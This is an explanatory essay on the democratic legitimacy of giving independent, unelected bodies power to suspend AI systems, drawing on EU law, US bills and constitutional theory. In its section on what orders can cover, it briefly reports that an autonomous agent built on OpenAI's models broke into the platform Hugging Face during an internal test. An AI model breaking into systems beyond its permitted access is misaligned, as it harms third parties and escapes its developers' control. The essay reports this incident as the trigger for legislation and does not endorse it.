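# Democratic Legitimacy of Independent Bodies with the Power to Suspend AI Systems

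## What it means to suspend an AI system, and who can do it now

The question of democratic legitimacy here is whether unelected officials should be allowed to switch off an AI system that millions of people use. Regulators have already come close to doing so. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The officials who gave the order were unelected, and no minister could have told them to withdraw it. Bills now before the US Congress would create broader powers, covering the training of a model as well as its sale. Most of them would give the power to a member of the president's cabinet rather than an independent body, which raises a different question of legitimacy.

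A suspension order is a binding order to stop or restrict the development, release or use of an AI system, usually for a limited time. An independent body is a public authority, such as many central banks, whose members elected politicians cannot instruct or dismiss at will. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared US state bills with the European Union's rules and found disagreement on key definitions and on scope, so this section explains what forms an order can take and what it can apply to.

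### What an order can hit

The obvious target of a suspension order is a company's product, such as a chatbot or a fleet of driverless taxis. When the product is suspended, the company loses revenue and its customers lose the service.

Governments also use AI systems themselves, to flag suspected welfare fraud or screen travellers at borders. An order to suspend one of these systems overrides a choice that ministers or legislators made, which is more delicate for an unelected official than stopping a sale. The American proposals mostly avoid this conflict. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

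The remaining target is a model that its developer is still training or uses only in-house. The FRONTIER Act would cover "development, deployment, or internal use", so an order could stop a training run. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is narrower. It would apply to companies that offer a system to others, and it would not count anything that happens during structured testing. It therefore might well not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

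### Suspending, restricting, recalling, invalidating

Suspending an AI system means stopping it with the prospect of restarting it, while restricting it means letting it run on narrower terms. Both count as suspension orders, and in practice they overlap. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have to be able to stop inference (the running of a model to answer requests), end all user access, cut off a single account or pattern of use, or shut the whole system down. The officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders that apply only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or that depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. For instance, an official could leave a model available to hospitals but close it to anonymous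 accounts.

A suspension can be reversed only if someone keeps the model. The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and without which the model does not exist. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, propose a different approach in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their own bill. A new agency would "supervise the destruction" of any system that met the bill's definition of superintelligence, which could not be undone.

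Recall is a term from product safety. The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching new customers, from recall, which takes it back from existing customers or disables it for them. Recall works well enough when a model runs on its developer's own servers, but badly once the developer has published the weights and strangers have copied them. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem. Unless it provided otherwise, an order under the Act would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models that developers train in substantial part on its outputs, and it would bind anyone who knowingly acted in concert with the developer. It would not bind a stranger who had a copy but no such connection to the developer.

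Invalidation differs from suspension. It is a ruling, usually by a court, that an AI system, or the legal basis for using it, is unlawful and has no effect. In 2020 a court in The Hague invalidated the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to predict welfare fraud, because the legislation violated the right to private life. An invalidation does not expire when a danger passes, so the government can use the system again only if the legislature passes a law that corrects the legal defect.

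### Legitimate, legal, popular, accountable

Democratic legitimacy is the quality of being rightly entitled to make binding decisions in a democracy. People often confuse it with legality, popularity and accountability. Legality means only that the law permits an act, as when a bylaw allows a traffic warden to ticket a hearse outside a funeral. Popularity is about how many people approve. A resident who closes her street to through traffic with her own bollards has no right to do so, even if her neighbours cheer. Accountability means having to explain oneself to somebody who can impose consequences, as a head teacher must when the school governors ask why snow shut the school. Legitimacy is easiest to see when people lose. A defendant's family may hate a guilty verdict and still accept that an unelected jury was the right body to reach it.

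In September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A legislator can infer from this that many voters would welcome a slowdown, but not that any particular official is entitled to order one, still less that the official should be independent of those voters.

### Who decides

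Existing law and the bills include three kinds of decision-maker: an elected executive and the ministers who answer to it, an independent body, and a court. The word "unelected" is too blunt to sort them. Nobody votes for the US Secretary of Commerce, but the president can dismiss the Secretary at any time and voters can dismiss the president, so the Secretary's orders are still indirectly linked to the ballot. Removal protection, a rule that an official can lose office only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, deliberately breaks that link. Judges have even stronger protection, but they can act only when somebody brings them a case.

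The table sorts the main current and proposed holders of the power to suspend by that test. Its last column covers independence from elected politicians, which is separate from independence from the AI industry.

| Who decides | What they can or could order | Standing, December 2026 | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities (EU AI Act) | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall of an AI system | In force | Varies by country |
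| European Commission (EU AI Act) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | In force | Partly |
| Data protection authorities (EU data protection law) | Limits or bans on processing personal data | In force | Yes |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of driverless-car permits | In force | No |
| US Commerce Department (export controls) | Limits on exporting a model, including access from abroad | In force | No |
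| Secretary of Homeland Security (AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917) | Slowing, cutting off or shutting down a system | Bill | No |
| Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925) | Suspension or restriction of development, deployment or internal use | Bill | No |
| Federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks (Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act) | Suspension of a model | Company draft | Yes, as a court |
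| Department of Artificial Intelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Pause on development, refusal of approval, ban on superintelligence | Bill | No |

The market surveillance authorities in the European rows are the national offices that police product safety. Under the AI Act they can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and can prohibit it themselves if the company does nothing. The Act obliges them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not bar ministers from dismissing their heads, and Spain, for one, gave the work to an agency attached to a ministry. The rules are stricter for systems used by police or border guards, for which governments must choose a data protection authority or a body with equivalent safeguards. The enforcement chapter has applied since 2 August 2026, but the authorities have less to enforce than the Act's drafters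 planned. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, until December 2027 or later. For now the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on social scoring, matter most.

In the EU, only the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Since August 2026 it has been able to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's independence is disputable. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove them only all together and by a two-thirds vote. But unlike a court or a data protection authority, the Commission also proposes EU laws and has a political programme.

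Data protection authorities are the clearest existing case of an independent body with something like a suspension power. EU law requires them to act free of outside influence and protects their members from dismissal except for serious misconduct or when they no longer meet the conditions of the post. They can stop an AI system only indirectly, by forbidding the processing of personal data. A system that cannot run without such data then has to stop, as ChatGPT did in Italy. A model that harmed people without mishandling their data would be outside their mandate.

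In the United States, the powers now used to suspend AI systems belong to state and federal executives. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, whose director serves at the governor's pleasure, suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. At the federal level, the Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology. Export restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, so using them to suspend AI systems is an improvisation. Part of the case for a purpose-built law is that it would state the grounds for suspension.

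None of the bills in the table would create an independent body with the power to suspend AI systems. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, all three presidential appointees. The FRONTIER Act uses the word "independent" for private assessors, called independent verification organisations, which would need a government licence and would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could order a suspension. Sanders and Casar propose an advisory board of experts, but a cabinet-level department would make the decisions. The Associated Press reported in September that, under their proposal, advanced systems would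 need federal approval before deployment.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the Commerce Department could only ask for a halt, and a judge of the federal district court in Washington would grant or refuse it. This description comes from Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an account in Politico. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had called for "a government agency with the authority to act on the results" of safety tests. The draft gives the agency less authority than that phrase might suggest, and Anthropic is proposing a law that would regulate it. The draft would also bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Read literally, that would seem to rule out a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June.

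The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity rule, but a narrower one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Secretary's power as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict models for other reasons. If Congress passed both this bill and the Kill Switch Act, the two could perhaps coexist, since a Homeland Security order would respond to an incident that had already happened.

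### Where the American bills stand

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and it remains in the Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

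Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other cosponsors (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas of catastrophic-risk regulation. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would instead set a federal floor and leave more protective state laws in place. No new bill text had followed a week later. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without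 him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in both houses in September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm also notes one plan that does call for an independent AI safety agency, from Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan. That plan is only a policy framework, and El-Sayed does not take office until January. Anthropic was showing its draft to lawmakers in October.

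Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, keeps his veto, and the new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override it. A federal suspension power in 2027 would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

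## The countermajoritarian objection, applied to AI

The usual objection to unelected officials overruling elected ones comes from American constitutional law, where the officials are judges. Its best-known version is in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), by the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel. In *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty*, Barry Friedman (1998) reduces it to a question: if democracy means responding to the popular will, what justifies a branch of government whose members do not answer to the people but can undo what the people decide?

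1. In a democracy, binding decisions belong to the people, who make them through the representatives they elect.
2. When the Supreme Court declares a statute or an elected executive's action unconstitutional, it overrides a decision of those representatives.
3. The people did not elect the judges and cannot vote them out.
4. A majority of the people's representatives cannot reverse the ruling by passing an ordinary law.
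5. Therefore constitutional review is undemocratic, and its defenders owe a special justification.

Bickel's second premise covers presidents and prime ministers as well as parliaments, because he counted "the action of an elected executive" alongside acts of the legislature (quoted in The American Prospect, 2005). The fourth premise separates constitutional review from the daily work of courts. A legislature can rewrite a statute that a judge has misread, but if the Supreme Court holds that the Constitution forbids the statute, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states to amend the Constitution. Bickel conceded that legislatures represent majorities imperfectly, but he still thought judicial review "a deviant institution in the American democracy". He did not want to abolish it, and he spent most of the book looking for the justification he thought it needed.

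### Waldron's stronger version

Defenders of courts often reply that judges protect rights better than politicians do, and that this is worth some loss of democracy. Jeremy Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) argues against this for a society that meets four assumptions: its democratic institutions, including a legislature elected by universal suffrage, work reasonably well; its courts do too; most of its people take individual and minority rights seriously; and they still disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights require. In such a society, Waldron argues, the legislature should settle these disagreements.

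His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of reasons for preferring one way of deciding over another. Outcome-related reasons favour whichever procedure is most likely to reach the right answer. Process-related reasons favour giving a particular person a say, whatever the answer. For example, a stranger on a bus may judge better than a mother whether her child deserves a scolding, but the decision is still the mother's. In politics, the main process-related reason is the equal right to vote.

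Waldron finds that neither legislatures nor courts clearly produce better outcomes. Legislators sometimes give in to prejudice, but so do judges. In *Korematsu* (1944), the Supreme Court refused to protect citizens of Japanese descent from wartime internment. He thinks legislatures have a much stronger case on process. He imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these particular people decided, and why a bare majority of them was enough. Legislators can answer that she and millions of others chose them in elections that counted everyone equally, and that they then voted as equals on behalf of those people. Judges can answer only that elected politicians appointed them, which Waldron calls "staggeringly inadequate" by comparison. He finds no fairness argument for letting judges decide cases by five-to-four votes, because they represent nobody.

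The same citizen could put both questions to an AI commission that voted three to two to suspend a chatbot she used for her work. The commissioners would represent nobody either. But Waldron's argument is against judicial review of legislation. He sets aside review of executive action, since almost everyone accepts that officials must stay within the law, though he remarks that the case against an unelected body that acted as an extra legislative chamber might be similar. How far his argument applies to a suspension body therefore depends largely on whether that body resembles a court striking down statutes or an inspector enforcing them.

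The other limit of Waldron's argument is that it concerns disagreement about rights, while disputes over AI systems are partly about facts. Skilled testers can find out whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and leaving that question to them does not insult a voter's equal standing. But testers have no special skill in deciding how much of that danger the public should bear in exchange for faster drug research, and Waldron's citizen is entitled to ask why their view on this should count for more than hers.

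One critic, Richard Fallon, accepts much of this but still defends the courts. In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008), he grants for the sake of argument that judges are no better than legislators at defining rights, but recommends that both be able to veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate rights. Applied to AI, this would let either a minister or an independent body stop a dangerous system. This arrangement works if wrongly stopping a system does much less harm than wrongly letting it continue. That may be true of an untested model that can attack computer networks, but it is less obviously true of a system that reads cancer scans, because suspending it would also harm patients. Waldron makes a parallel point about courts, which can violate rights by striking down a statute that protected them.

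### Four cases

One premise of the countermajoritarian objection, that voters cannot remove the people who decide, is true of every independent body. Whether the other premises hold depends on what the body stops and what kind of law gives it authority.

| Case | Does the order override an elected decision? | Can a legislative majority undo it? | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private product that no legislature specifically authorised | No | Usually | Weak |
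| System that an elected government uses under a statute | Yes, if the statute calls for that system | Yes, unless higher law protects the order | Strong |
| Suspension that the elected leader opposes | Only if the leader had lawfully decided the matter | Yes, if the leader signs the law or the legislature can outvote a veto | Moderate |
| Body that ordinary legislation cannot change | Not always at first | No | Strong |

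The Italian order against ChatGPT in 2023 is an example of an independent body acting against a private product. No parliament had voted to make ChatGPT available in Italy. OpenAI released it without asking permission because nothing forbade it. The data protection authority then applied an EU law that the European Parliament and the member governments had adopted. This did not override an elected decision, just as a fire inspector who closes a nightclub does not override the city council. The legislators could also change the law, although Italy's parliament could not do so alone.

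An objector might answer that a legislature's inaction is also a decision. This is sometimes true. If Congress debated a licensing system for AI and voted it down, and an agency then stretched an old consumer law to create one anyway, the agency would in effect be defying Congress. But existing laws remain in force when a legislature passes no new ones, and an official who enforces them as written is doing what elected legislators asked.

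Suppose a parliament instructs its welfare office to score claims with an AI system, and an independent body orders the office to stop. Bickel's objection applies here because unelected people have reversed a choice made by elected representatives. If the statute only permits the office to "use automated tools", however, officials chose the system, and stopping it leaves parliament's decision intact. The objection is also weaker if parliament created both the welfare system and the independent body, because it can then settle the conflict by amending one of its own laws.

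In the European Union, a national parliament often cannot override a suspension, because EU law prevails over national statutes. Once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, the independent authorities that supervise police and border systems will be able to halt a system that a national parliament wanted, and the parliament will not be able to exempt it. The national government did have a vote when the EU adopted the AI Act, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Courts have gone further and struck down legislation, as the court in The Hague did with SyRI. The FRONTIER Act would exempt lawful federal activity, so Congress would mostly avoid this problem.

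Opposition from an elected leader is harder to classify. Matteo Salvini, then Italy's deputy prime minister, publicly called the ChatGPT order disproportionate, and the order stood. President Trump wrote in September that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Suppose an independent commission set up by Congress suspended a model that Trump wanted to keep running. Both he and the members of Congress who wrote the commission's mandate could point to their election. Bickel's premise concerns an executive's *action*, and a post on social media is not one. If the law gave the decision to the commission, the suspension would not override any decision by the president. It would be different if he had lawfully ordered a department to use the model. Even then,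 as Waldron notes, an executive's electoral credentials are subject to the rule of law.

The bills now before Congress avoid the countermajoritarian objection because the officials who could order a suspension answer to the president. The bills also offer little protection if the president thinks, as Trump has said, that AI danger is a hoax.

The remaining case is a body that ordinary legislation cannot change. Europe's data protection authorities are partly in this position. EU legislators can rewrite the rules that the authorities enforce, but the EU treaties require that independent authorities enforce them, and changing the treaties requires the agreement of every member state. Legislatures would have even less control over a commission written into a national constitution, or an international agency whose founding treaty let it halt training runs. Such a body might not override anyone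 at first, but the problem would arise later, when a legislature wanted to permit a system and could not.

Waldron rejects the argument that people consent to an entrenched bill of rights if they are free to amend their constitution and don't. Amendment usually takes a supermajority, so a citizen on the losing side can ask why the rules favour the judges' view over that of an ordinary majority. This objection is stronger for AI, because people who drafted an entrenched mandate in 2027 would be binding the voters of 2047 on machines that nobody in 2027 had seen. Even ordinary American statutes are somewhat entrenched, since a president who likes an agency can veto its abolition.

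### When the legislature gives the choice away

Bickel's objection mostly fails against an order that stops a private product. A stronger objection is that the legislature has handed a political choice to people whom voters cannot remove. John Locke made the classic case for this objection in 1690, arguing that the people lend a legislature its power to make laws, so the legislature has no right to pass that power to somebody else.

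The Italian case shows why the complaint has some force. EU data protection law lets a company process personal data without consent when it has a legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it, so someone has to weigh the two. EU legislators adopted the rule in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared, and could not have had a view on whether a chatbot's usefulness justified training it on the writings of strangers. Waldron leaves open whether his argument applies to cases like this, where officials and courts apply a statute that is old or needs a great deal of interpretation. He says that extending it to them might look like a reductio of his position or like an attractive application of it.

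A law written specifically for AI would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a statute permits suspension for "imminent catastrophic risk", the phrase in the FRONTIER Act, without specifying a probability. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths qualifies would depend on how much danger people should tolerate and who should bear it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary would decide, and voters could punish the president for that decision. If Congress instead had commissioners with removal protection apply the same standard, voters could not directly punish anyone for the decision.

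Congress could take back the power to suspend AI systems by ordinary law, which weakens the objection, but in practice legislators may be glad to be rid of that power. Waldron reports speculation that American legislatures take rights less seriously because they know the courts are there as a backup, though he does not claim to know how far this is true. Congress could similarly leave the hard questions about AI to a commission and then blame it for the answers.

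Unlike Bickel's objection to judicial review, the objection to AI suspension bodies grows stronger as their commissioners make more of the political choices. Commissioners make few of these choices if they must suspend any model that fails a published test, but nearly all of them if they may act "in the public interest". A legislature can therefore weaken the objection by deciding more itself. Without some limit, the objection would also apply to central banks that set interest rates. Most people will count that against the objection, though some critics of central banks will count it in the objection's favour.

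### Do unelected bodies stay close to the majority?

Another answer to Bickel is that unelected bodies do not thwart majorities for long. The political scientist Robert Dahl tested this claim on the US Supreme Court in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957). He had no reliable polls for most of the Court's history, so he used the "lawmaking majority" instead, meaning the majorities in both chambers that passed a law and the president who approved it.

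Dahl looked at the 38 cases in which the Court struck down federal legislation within four years of its enactment, when the majority behind it was probably still in power. Twenty-three concerned major policy, and in 17 of those Congress eventually got the policy it wanted, sometimes within a year. The Court held out longest over child labour. Congress outlawed it in 1916, but the Court blocked that law in 1918 and a second attempt in 1922, and did not accept a ban until 1941. Dahl concluded that the Court's views were "never for long out of line" with those of lawmaking majorities.

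Appointments explain most of this. A seat had come open every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two justices per term. The result would carry over to an AI commission only if its seats turned over at a similar rate. A commission whose members all began long terms on the same day could stay out of line with the elected majority for years. Delay would also matter more for an AI commission, because "a few years", which Dahl regarded as modest for the Court, is longer than most AI models stay in commercial use.

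Dahl's finding also applies better to lawmaking majorities than to the officials below them. He thought the Court was most effective when it set limits for agencies and state governments, where no determined national majority opposed it. An AI commission would spend nearly all its time on decisions of that scale, and could prevail in most of them without Congress noticing.

Later researchers have compared the Court with public opinion directly. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, asked Americans in 2010, 2020 and 2021 how they would decide 32 prominent cases then before the justices. In the first two surveys, the Court's position was almost exactly that of the average American. By 2021, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Court was to the right of roughly three quarters of the public. But in the term that ended in 2025, the same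 researchers found that it agreed with majority opinion in every major ruling they polled, according to Wake Up To Politics' *The Supreme Court Is The Median Voter*, and Malhotra said that the alignment "fluctuates".

This evidence modestly supports the reply. One death and one appointment moved the Court far from public opinion. Malhotra suspects that the justices give some weight to popularity when choosing cases, which may partly explain why the Court later moved back. An AI commission would have less freedom to choose its cases, because many would arise from accidents and attacks. The Court's standing with the public was also at a record low in the same term that its rulings matched public opinion.

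Waldron's citizen wants to know why these people should decide at all, and even perfect agreement with majority opinion would not answer her. A king who used polls to match majority opinion on every question would still be an unelected ruler.

### Opinion polls and permission

Polls largely favour supporters of a power to suspend AI systems. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Roughly three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

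In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good; a third saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Very few wanted AI stopped completely, and more wanted the government to restrict it than to promote it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

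In the most relevant poll, by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and the Harris Poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*, 2026). In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) had reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency. Neither result shows that voters want an independent agency. A bipartisan agency has members from both parties, but a president could still be free to dismiss all of them.

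Even if a future poll found 74% support for an independent commission with the power to suspend AI systems, the commission would have no authority until a legislature created it. Poll respondents choose among options that someone else wrote, and they do not have to say what the power should cover or what they would give up for it. Respondents to the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A legislator voting on a bill has to reconcile those wishes or choose between them, and can lose office over the result. Public opinion also changes, so if a poll majority could authorise a suspension in October, a different majority could cancel it in March, and there would be little point in making the body independent.

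Ballot measures have legal effect. According to Crowell & Moring, voters passed more than 40 measures in November to restrict data centres, but these covered the buildings, not the models that run inside them. The firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That gives the new members a reason to legislate, but no guidance on what the law should say. Dahl warned that an election almost never shows whether a majority supports one policy over another, because voters choose candidates, not policies.

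Polls suggest that overruling an elected president may not always be countermajoritarian. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. If an independent commission suspended a model over his objection, it might well be acting as most Americans wished. The commission's authority would still have to come from the statute.

### Who authorised the developers?

Advocates of a suspension power can raise the same objection against AI companies, whose unelected leaders make decisions that change how hundreds of millions of people work and learn. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) provides a theoretical basis for this argument. Lazar examines "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people now deal with one another, including search engines, social networks and chatbots. He argues that these systems shape the relations they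 carry, and that whoever controls them holds a kind of governing power. In his view, this power can be proper only if it is used for justified ends, through legitimate procedures, and by people with the authority to use it.

Most AI companies would struggle to meet the condition about authority. Trump said after a recent White House meeting that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, but a constitution that the governed neither wrote nor ratified does little to meet that condition. Respondents in the CBS poll also tended not to think that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own.

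Asking who would otherwise decide is a good reply to Bickel when the body suspends a private product. His argument assumes that the people's representatives would decide if the unelected body did not, but when no legislature has considered a chatbot, that decision falls to the company. Waldron himself says that legitimacy is partly comparative, and a commission that acts under a statute, and whose orders a court can check, has a better claim to it than the company does.

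The company can reply that, like a baker selling bread, it needs no mandate from voters because customers who dislike its product can go elsewhere. This is a good answer when the product affects only customers who can leave, but not when a model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, because the patients never agreed to anything. So developers most need authorisation for the risks they impose on outsiders, which are also the risks that the American suspension bills chiefly address.

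The counter-question is a much weaker reply to the complaint about delegation. If developers hold power without authority, it does not follow that independent commissioners have authority. There may just be two groups whom nobody can vote out. The counter-question also doesn't help when the body suspends a system that an elected government chose to use, since someone with a mandate authorised that system. It may even weaken the case for an entrenched body, because a legislature can regulate a company by ordinary law but cannot change an entrenched body that way.

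The question does show that leaving AI companies alone is also a choice about who governs, and that this choice needs a defence as much as regulation does. But it gives no reason to prefer an independent body to an elected one. If the problem with developers is that voters never authorised them, a minister whom voters can remove would solve it at least as well as a commissioner whom they cannot. Supporters of an independent commissioner therefore also need to explain why being hard to remove is an advantage.

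## Why a democracy might give this power to an unelected body

Officials who are hard to remove are useful when voters want someone to keep a promise that a removable official would be tempted to break. Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, treats this as the main reason governments now give power to independent regulators. Other writers defend independence on grounds of expertise, the protection of elections and minorities, freedom from arbitrary power, or impartiality. These arguments support somewhat different bodies, and the argument from expertise may justify only an advisory body.

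### Keeping a promise past the next election

Majone starts from the limited terms of democratic governments. Regular elections restrain the winners, but they also give politicians little reason to pursue a policy whose benefits will come only after the next election. A parliament also cannot stop its successor from reversing what it did. One of Majone's examples is the public utility, which must invest in pipes or power stations that have no other use. Once the company has built them, politicians can please voters by holding prices below cost, and a company that foresees this will not build. American cities regulated their utilities throughout the nineteenth century. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created state commissions to regulate them, and some economic historians think they did so because investors did not trust the cities.

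Central banks are the best-known case. A government that sets interest rates may cut them before an election to produce a short boom. Businesses and unions learn to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without much of the boom. People have less reason to expect a pre-election cut from a central bank that politicians cannot instruct.

Halting a popular AI system creates a similar temptation, because the costs arrive at once and the benefits may arrive years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt would cost 10 now in lost business and services and would avert an expected loss of 15 after the next election. If present and later losses count equally, the halt has a net benefit of 5. A government that gives later losses half the weight of present ones values the averted loss at only 7.5, so it does not halt the system. It would do so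 only if it gave later losses more than two thirds the weight of present ones. A commission whose members serve past the election, and who give later losses a weight of 0.9, values the averted loss at 13.5 and halts the system.

The effect on the developer is larger. Say that thorough safety work before release would cost the developer 2 and remove the danger, and that a halt would cost it 6 of the 10. A developer that expects no halt saves the 2, and the public bears the expected loss of 15. A developer that expects the commission to act will spend 2 to avoid losing 6. The danger disappears, nobody has to halt anything, and society pays 2 where it would have paid 15. Most of the benefit therefore comes from orders that the commission never issues. (If the developer had to pay for the harm itself, it would do the safety work anyway, and much of the case for the commission would go.)

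Even a commission with a longer horizon may fail to halt a dangerous model. Suppose that by the time the danger comes to light, hospitals and schools have built the model into their work, and a halt would cause a loss of 16. A commission that weighed every loss in full would then leave the model running, and a developer that foresaw this would gain more by signing up hospitals quickly than by making the model safe. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* illustrates it with kidnapping. Paying the ransom may look best in any particular case, but if a government is known never to pay, kidnappers have less to gain. To deter developers in the same way, the commission would have to follow a rule written before the model existed, by somebody with the authority to make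 it.

The example also assumes that the government and the commission agree about the 10 and the 15, and differ only over time. An expected loss of 15 might mean a 1% chance of losing 1,500. A minister who thinks the chance is 0.5% expects a loss of 7.5 without discounting the future at all, and refuses to halt for reasons that have nothing to do with elections. From outside, this minister looks the same as a short-sighted one. A commission that overrules a short-sighted government may be doing what voters would want on reflection, but one that overrules a minister who honestly judges the risk to be lower is replacing an elected person's judgement with its own. Legislators can reduce the ambiguity by agreeing on the costs and the tolerable risk before a case arises, though they cannot agree in advance on the probability that a particular model is dangerous.

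Commissioners have biases of their own. The public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, but will rarely notice a cure that arrived late because they halted a model. If they count the losses from a halt at half their value, they will accept a loss of 10 to avert a loss of 6. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, adds that delegation makes a policy more credible only if the agent does not share the politicians' short-sightedness and is free from their influence. That influence can be informal. Majone recounts that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed the authority to go easy on a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

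In the United States, the law is now an obstacle to making such a body independent. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Commissioners whom the president can dismiss have roughly the same time horizon as the president.

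Developers might also want an independent body to hold this power. Like a utility, an AI company spends large sums on equipment before it earns anything, so it has reason to fear a government that halts models for political advantage. Creating an independent body with a published mandate would commit the government to halting dangerous models and leaving the others alone. Majone concedes, however, that elected politicians can transfer their powers to such a body but "cannot transfer their own legitimacy", which he thinks may sometimes be the greatest drawback of delegation. To address this, he would require the body to give reasons and submit to review, and would give politicians a known procedure for overruling it.

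### Knowing the facts and choosing the risk

People more often defend independent regulators for their expertise. Majone doubts that this explains delegation, since elected politicians write very detailed tax law with the help of consultants and their own officials. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise is necessary but cannot be the reason for independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. On this view, the need for expertise justifies an advisory board like the one in the Sanders and Casar proposal.

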